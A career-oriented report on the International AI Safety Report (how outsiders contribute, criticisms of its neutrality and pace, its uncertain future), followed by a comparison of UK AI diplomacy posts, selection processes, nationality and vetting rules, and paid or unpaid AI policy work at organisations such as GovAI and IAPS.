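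People can also contribute without joining either team. The writers ask specialists to informally review particular sections, so the way to become an informal reviewer is to publish work that a section has to cover accurately. Some people stay involved this way. Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South were authors of the 2025 edition and informal reviewers of the next.

Organisations, including small ones, review the consolidated draft. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* lists four Australian contributors from civil society and industry: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. A junior employee at a small organisation could well draft its comments.

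Nomination to the Expert Advisory Panel is much less likely, because each country has one place and its government fills it. Australia had not yet named anyone in July 2025, and eventually chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. Most nominees hold posts of about that rank. A newcomer is more likely to read the draft for the nominee, although the contributor pages don't list that work.

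### Three complaints about the Report

The Report makes no policy recommendations, which may frustrate people who want governments to act. The UK government ruled them out at Bletchley, before writing began. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" but does not advise governments on how to resolve it. Those that act early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

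The argument for this restraint is that it lets governments with very different policies accept the same account of the evidence, and lets scientists write that account without bargaining over each line. Contributors can still give their opinions elsewhere. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said, speaking as a researcher and not as the Chair, that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. When the podcast's host asked Clare for his personal view, he mentioned better evaluations and possible transparency requirements for AI companies.

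Neutrality has not kept every government involved, however. In July 2025 the United States had a nominee on the panel, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States. If the report had made recommendations, more countries would probably have left, but that is a guess.

The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem. At the hearing in November 2023, the MP Aaron Bell asked Clifford whether a report that 28 countries had to agree would be "instantly outdated". Clifford answered that this was why the next summit was only six months away, and that Bengio had understood the urgency. Bengio delivered the interim report on time, but the gap between full editions has since grown to a year.

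In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have since far exceeded that figure. The team publishes Key Updates because, according to the foreword to the *First Key Update* (2025), a yearly publication cannot keep up when important changes take months, or sometimes weeks. The two updates of 2025 came out within about six weeks of each other, so the team can produce them quickly when people are available to write.

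The newest complaint about the report is that it overlaps with the UN's scientific panel, which is awkward for Bengio because he helps to lead both. The two have even reached much the same conclusion about evidence arriving too late. The best defence of keeping them separate predates the panel. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), proposed a broad UN process alongside a separate yearly assessment of the risks of advanced AI, led mostly by independent scientists. It argued that a specialised group could work faster and in more technical depth, but might lose its speed and focus if the UN ran both.

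The same paper criticised the Report for involving too few people and having too short a mandate. It called for more countries and sources, and a permanent institution to house the work.

In 2026 Bengio's team adopted part of this division of labour. It restricted the Report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The new edition still discusses jobs and human autonomy, so the boundary is not very strict. Prospective writers who specialise in areas such as discrimination or energy use now have fewer openings, while those with expertise in biological weapons, hacking or loss of control have a stronger case for being included.

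It is harder to say now than in 2024 whether this justifies having two bodies. The Carnegie paper assumed that the UN would be slow, but the UN panel published its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face within weeks. The Report's remaining advantages are depth and an established team of writers.

### Whether there will be a third edition

No public source shows that anyone has commissioned a third edition or agreed to pay for one. In early 2025 the UK government said it would provide the secretariat until participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", and that Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025. It expected talks at the UN, in the network of AI safety institutes and elsewhere to inform the choice of home, but no one has announced one. The government has since broken up DSIT, the department that promised to provide the secretariat.

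Some signs suggest that the work will continue. When the government withdrew the 2025 edition from its website, it sent readers to a separate site for the Report, where it said future reports would appear. The Geneva summit would be an obvious occasion for the next edition. If that edition takes as long to prepare as the last, its planners should already be at work.

AISI's 2024 advert put the budget under the same heading as recruiting writers, which suggests that at least some of the writers' pay came from the British government, even though their contracts were with Mila. No public breakdown of the funding has been found. According to Mila, the UN panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

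## UK posts in AI diplomacy and how to enter the field

The British government needs people for AI diplomacy year-round, even though summit teams break up after each meeting and nobody has announced another edition of the Report. Officials prepare positions for the G7, manage relations with the United States and Canada, and explain to ministers what new models can do. The government advertises many of these posts publicly, so outsiders can see in some detail what they require.

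### Which department does what

Until July 2026, DSIT led most of this work. Its AI International Team handled policy towards other countries on safety and growth. AISI, then also part of DSIT, supplied technical knowledge and worked with similar institutes abroad. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) ran the embassies and foreign policy as a whole.

When the government broke up DSIT that month, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The business department is also responsible for some AI policy, including growth and infrastructure, and seven weeks later the government still hadn't settled where a few of DSIT's functions would go, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).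 It is unclear where the AI International Team went, but the Cabinet Office seems most likely, since it published *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) in October. Under that agreement, AISI and its Canadian counterpart will explore staff exchanges, which could let AISI's staff work abroad without becoming diplomats.

The FCDO's share is clearest in the preparations for 2027, when the UK will chair the G20, a group of large economies. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said that the prime minister had made AI a central focus of that presidency and that AISI would help to shape technical standards. But when the MP Victoria Collins asked which aspects of AI security the presidency would cover, it was an FCDO minister who answered, promising details after the G20's Miami summit, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial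 Intelligence* (2026). Officials in all these places have to agree on a British position before they can present it to anyone else.

The government also recruits temporary staff for summits. In November 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions jobs site carried an advert for someone to run a summit's operations, working directly with the prime minister's office and the sherpa for the G7 and G20. It helps to search for posts under old department names as well as new ones. In September 2026 the government was still using the abolished department's name to recruit for DSIT's *AI Industry Opportunities Advisor*.

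### Four posts compared

DSIT's *International AI Senior Policy Advisor* (May 2026) advertised the job closest to full-time AI diplomacy. The other three posts are at the FCDO. Government Science and Engineering's *Head of International Technology Department* (2023) advertised the most senior of them, but it is a short notice now mainly of historical interest. FCDO's *Science and Innovation Policy Advisor*, which closed in March 2025, was for a job at the Washington embassy. FCDO's *Technology, Geopolitics and Information Manipulation* offered a part-time research fellowship in 2026.

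| Employer and post | Duties | Grade | Pay | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT: adviser for the Americas, the G7 and regulation | Lead AI relations with the US and Canada; negotiate G7 texts; manage one official | Not stated, probably Grade 7 | £54,415–£64,995 | International experience; politically sensitive work across government; leadership |
| FCDO: head of international technology | Build technology partnerships; coordinate work in multilateral bodies; lead FCDO thinking on new technology | SCS1 | Not stated | Not in the short notice |
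| FCDO: science and innovation adviser, Washington | Report on US policy; build contacts; brief the ambassador; look after British visitors | HEO | $85,358 | Relevant degree; 4–6 years' experience, or less with an advanced degree |
| FCDO: senior research fellow | Advise on technology and geopolitics; oversee a research programme | Professorial level | Not stated | PhD; at least 10 years of research; strong publications |

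HEO (Higher Executive Officer) is a middle grade. The grades above it are, in ascending order, SEO (Senior Executive Officer), Grade 7, Grade 6 and SCS1, the lowest rank of the Senior Civil Service. The DSIT adviser would manage an SEO, so Grade 7 is a reasonable guess for the adviser's grade.

Each senior adviser in the AI International Team leads on a part of the world, an international forum and one or more policy topics. For this post the forum was the G7, and the holder would negotiate its texts line by line for the UK. They would also have to persuade American and Canadian officials to cooperate, and make sure that British plans for regulation took account of what other countries were doing. DSIT warned that the focus would probably change as technology and politics changed.

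The Washington job involves much less AI work than its title might suggest. The embassy listed AI among six fields of interest, but it named health, synthetic biology and biosecurity, and clean energy as the areas the adviser would lead on. A separate technology policy team at the embassy presumably does most of the AI work. Still, the adviser would get to know people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks who would be useful contacts in a later AI post.

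The fellowship is closer to the subject, since the fellow would help officials judge different ways of governing new technologies. Much of the rest of the work concerns disinformation, protest and the effects of technology on conflict between states. The fellow works about two days a week for two years and stays employed by a university. The FCDO was looking for one established professor, so a doctoral student would do better to aim for the research programme that the professor oversees.

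### What the FCDO's cuts mean for applicants

The FCDO is shrinking. It had about 17,000 staff, 9,400 of them in the UK, when its top official, Olly Robbins, set out plans to cut up to a quarter of its headcount, according to Civil Service World's *Olly Robbins*. It had also agreed to cut its administration budget by 17% by 2029–30. In December 2025 it gave official notice of up to 1,885 potential redundancies, according to Devex's *UK's aid department defends major staff cuts as MPs fear brain drain*. Fewer people have left so far. Between June and August 2026, 375 civil servants left as part of the restructure, according to UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026).

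Most of the cuts fall on staff in Britain. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Lois Austin, an official of the PCS trade union, told MPs that the restructure did not cover the overseas network. An adviser's job in Washington should therefore be safer than a similar one in London. But Robbins said in Civil Service World's *FCDO’s domestic staff to ‘bear brunt’ of job cuts, perm sec says* that embassy staff may have to give British businesses more help where the trade department has cut back. In a small embassy, that could leave less time for AI policy.

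The mood at headquarters is bad. FCDO members of the PCS union voted 78% in favour of strike action on a 53% turnout (Markson, 2026, *FCDO officials vote for strike action over restructure plans*). In PoliticsHome's *Foreign Office leaderless amid restructuring and strategy*, an official compared the scramble for remaining jobs to "a horrible game of musical chairs".

This will probably mean tougher competition for outsiders. The DSIT advert included the Civil Service's interview scheme for officials at risk of redundancy who meet a job's minimum requirements. A diplomat who has just lost a job in London may have years of the negotiating experience that DSIT wanted. An applicant from a think tank would have to offer something else, such as a better understanding of AI models.

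### One selection process, step by step

In early 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, with pay of £40,415 to £48,620. The advert set out every stage of selection. Transformative AI means systems powerful enough to change society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. The officer would work with Whitehall rather than other governments, helping to plan which ministers and senior officials AISI should brief, finding out how advanced AI might affect departments such as health and defence, and preparing AISI's leaders for meetings.

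1. Applicants submitted a CV and a 500-word personal statement. They had to explain how well they understood AI technology and its connection with national security, and give examples of getting results while technology or politics was changing quickly.
2. Successful applicants had a 20-minute screening interview.
3. They completed a written exercise at home.
4. They had a 50-minute interview about their experience.
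5. A senior civil servant interviewed them for 30 minutes before signing off the appointment.

Applicants could use AI tools to help with the application, but every example had to be true and come from their own experience.

AISI's recruiters may keep applicants who do well but don't get the job on a reserve list for 12 months, and could offer them a similar post, possibly at a lower grade. They might also offer a lower-grade post to someone who narrowly missed the standard, so it is worth applying for a job that looks slightly too senior.

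DSIT used a similar process to recruit its G7 adviser, with a 750-word statement and three interviews. If too many people applied, DSIT could first screen them on the statement alone, so the statement might matter more than the CV. The first interview covered experience and motivation. For the second, DSIT sent candidates a task in advance and assessed how they communicated, led and worked at speed. The third was with senior leaders.

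New entrants normally start at the bottom of the pay range, so an outsider should have expected £40,415 at AISI or £54,415 at DSIT. Pay depends more on the grade than on whether the work is international. AISI advertised its *Strategy Lead* post at the same range as the DSIT adviser post, and in July 2026 it advertised its *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* post at £44,620 to £52,090.

### Nationality, vetting and visas

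Many readers will be ineligible for these jobs because of the nationality rules, which were the same in the AISI and DSIT adverts. British and Irish nationals could apply, as could Commonwealth citizens who already had the right to work in the UK. Citizens of the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and their family members, could apply if they had settled or pre-settled status (the residence rights Britain created for Europeans after Brexit) or had made a valid application for it. A few other groups, including some Turkish nationals, also qualified.

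An Indian or Nigerian citizen with the right to work in Britain could therefore apply. Most Americans could not, even if they already worked in London, and neither could most EU citizens who moved to Britain after 2020. Neither campaign offered visa sponsorship, so a Canadian living in Ottawa would have needed to get the right to work some other way.

Both posts also required a criminal record check and Security Check clearance, a form of national security vetting. The FCDO's research fellow needs a higher level, Developed Vetting, which usually takes four to eight months. The FCDO withdraws the offer if the fellow fails the vetting. The Washington embassy promised to hire without regard to citizenship, but applicants would presumably still need permission to work in the United States.

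### The skills employers wanted

Almost every post involves writing short, accurate briefs. The Washington adviser would write for the ambassador and explain science to people with no background in it. AISI's engagement officer would turn the work of its technical teams into slides and briefings for ministers. A good way to practise is to summarise a difficult paper in a page, then ask someone who knows the subject to look for mistakes and someone new to it to point out anything unclear.

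Drafting agreed text is a rarer skill. The DSIT adviser would need to know which words Britain could give up, which it had to keep, and what another delegation might accept instead. People outside government seldom get to practise this with states, but editing a joint statement by several organisations involves some of the same problems.

Officials also need to manage many parties at once. DSIT wanted someone who could keep several departments agreed on one position while negotiating with foreign governments, and AISI wanted someone who could deal with departments whose priorities conflicted. Experience running a conference or a large research project would help, although DSIT specifically wanted people who had done politically sensitive work across government.

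The employers differed most on technical knowledge. AISI wanted a "deep understanding" of AI technology, including how developers build the most advanced systems and how those systems could threaten national security. DSIT listed no technical knowledge for its G7 adviser. An applicant who understands AI but has never worked in government therefore had a better chance at AISI, and an experienced diplomat had a better chance at DSIT. A negotiator can ask AISI's specialists for help, but needs to know enough to question their answers and to notice when a change of wording alters the technical meaning.

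### How well the usual career advice holds up

80,000 Hours' *Diplomacy* is a detailed guide from a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. Written by people who worked in American diplomacy, it covers the drawbacks candidly. Diplomats have limited influence, particularly at first, and can take decades to reach a senior post. The US Foreign Service has more than 8,000 generalists, but there are only about 200 ambassador posts. New diplomats have little control over where they are posted, and may have to carry out policies they disagree with.

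For someone who cares mainly about AI, rotation is probably the worst of these. American and British diplomats are generalists who may move between political reporting, press work, business relations and helping citizens abroad, so a new recruit could wait years for a post involving AI. Applying for a specific job, such as the one at DSIT, largely avoids this, but it means competing with people who already have experience.

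80,000 Hours also presents diplomacy as a stable career, which is hard to reconcile with the FCDO's cuts. 80,000 Hours is more persuasive when it claims that most diplomats lack technical training and that people who have it could contribute a lot. But DSIT's advert suggests that such training may help people do the job better without helping them much to get it.

It also suggests that diplomats from smaller countries may rise faster and have more influence. The Geneva summit fits this, since a small group of Swiss officials is running an event that most large countries will attend. To work on it, though, a Swiss graduate would have had to join one of the ministries first.

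For most Europeans, the realistic place to start is their own country's government, because foreign ministries generally reserve diplomatic careers for citizens. Pre-Brexit advice that Europeans could join the British civil service is out of date for anyone without settled or pre-settled status. National systems can also be hard to leave and re-enter. In Germany, for example, officials tend to stay for life and seldom move to think tanks and back, so it makes sense to try an internship before committing.

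People who want to work at an international organisation are usually advised to start in a government ministry, because governments make the decisions that the organisation's staff prepare, and because moving from a ministry to an international body is easier than the reverse. This is good advice for the UN, where the scientific panel's secretariat doesn't direct the panel's work. The case for it is weaker for the EU, because the European Commission negotiated the Paris statement on the EU's behalf and AI regulation is largely made in Brussels.

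Americans without a graduate degree can also enter diplomacy through the Rangel and Pickering fellowships, which help pay for graduate school. 80,000 Hours says they take fewer than 50 people a year, but does not make clear whether that is for each fellowship or for both together. It also does not give the number of applicants, so readers cannot work out the acceptance rate from that figure.

### Paid and unpaid work outside government

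Several organisations offer paid work on international AI policy that isn't subject to the government's nationality rules. One example is GovAI's one-year Research Scholar post. Scholars in London typically earn £75,000 to £95,000, and GovAI can sponsor UK visas. The post has no formal educational requirements, though the most promising candidates usually have a graduate degree or relevant experience. Applicants go through a written application, an abstract reasoning test, a paid work test, two interviews and reference checks.

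The bottom of that range is about £20,000 more than a new DSIT adviser negotiating for Britain would have earned. Pensions narrow the gap to about £12,000, because DSIT contributed £15,764 a year on top of the starting salary, while GovAI contributes 10%, or £7,500 on £75,000. A scholar has to find another job after a year, because GovAI does not renew the contract.

Some scholars have used the year to get closer to diplomacy. They have gone on secondment to governments, and at least one launched an organisation to run international discussions of AI governance. GovAI also welcomes people who want to organise events or advise policymakers instead of writing papers.

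The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, works more directly on relations between governments. In early 2026 it advertised for one or two researchers and a manager for a team of four (*International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*). Salaries ran from $61,000 for a research associate to $130,000 for a senior researcher or manager. Staff could work remotely from most countries, and IAPS could sometimes sponsor visas.

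That team studies how competition between the United States and China could increase the risks from AI, and it has advised organisers of track 2 talks on their agendas. Its researchers either work on strategy or follow Chinese sources. Those who follow Chinese sources need to read policy documents in Mandarin, though IAPS expected even strong candidates to rely partly on dictionaries or machine translation. Knowledge of China could therefore make up for a lack of government experience. IAPS selected candidates through written questions, a written task, an interview and reference checks.

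People who prefer organising to research could look at the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that runs the International Dialogue on AI Safety, which brings together senior computer scientists and governance experts from several countries. In late 2025 the forum advertised for its second operations generalist. The job was open to both early-career and experienced applicants, and the forum offered to pay for work samples and trials, depending on where the applicant lived.

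Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce is unpaid. In summer 2026, it asked participants to work remotely in small research teams for eight hours a week over 12 weeks. It was for mid-career and senior professionals moving into AI governance, not students. One project compared a weak international AI treaty with no treaty, and another looked at how middle powers could put limits on dangerous AI into law.

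The taskforce lets a lawyer or cybersecurity specialist who can't afford to leave a job test their interest in the field and produce something to show employers. It can also lead to useful contacts, such as Elizabeth Dearden-Williams, the expert for one of the 2026 projects, who worked at AISI. Arcadia Impact called the programme selective but gave no acceptance rate. GovAI and IAPS gave none in their adverts either.
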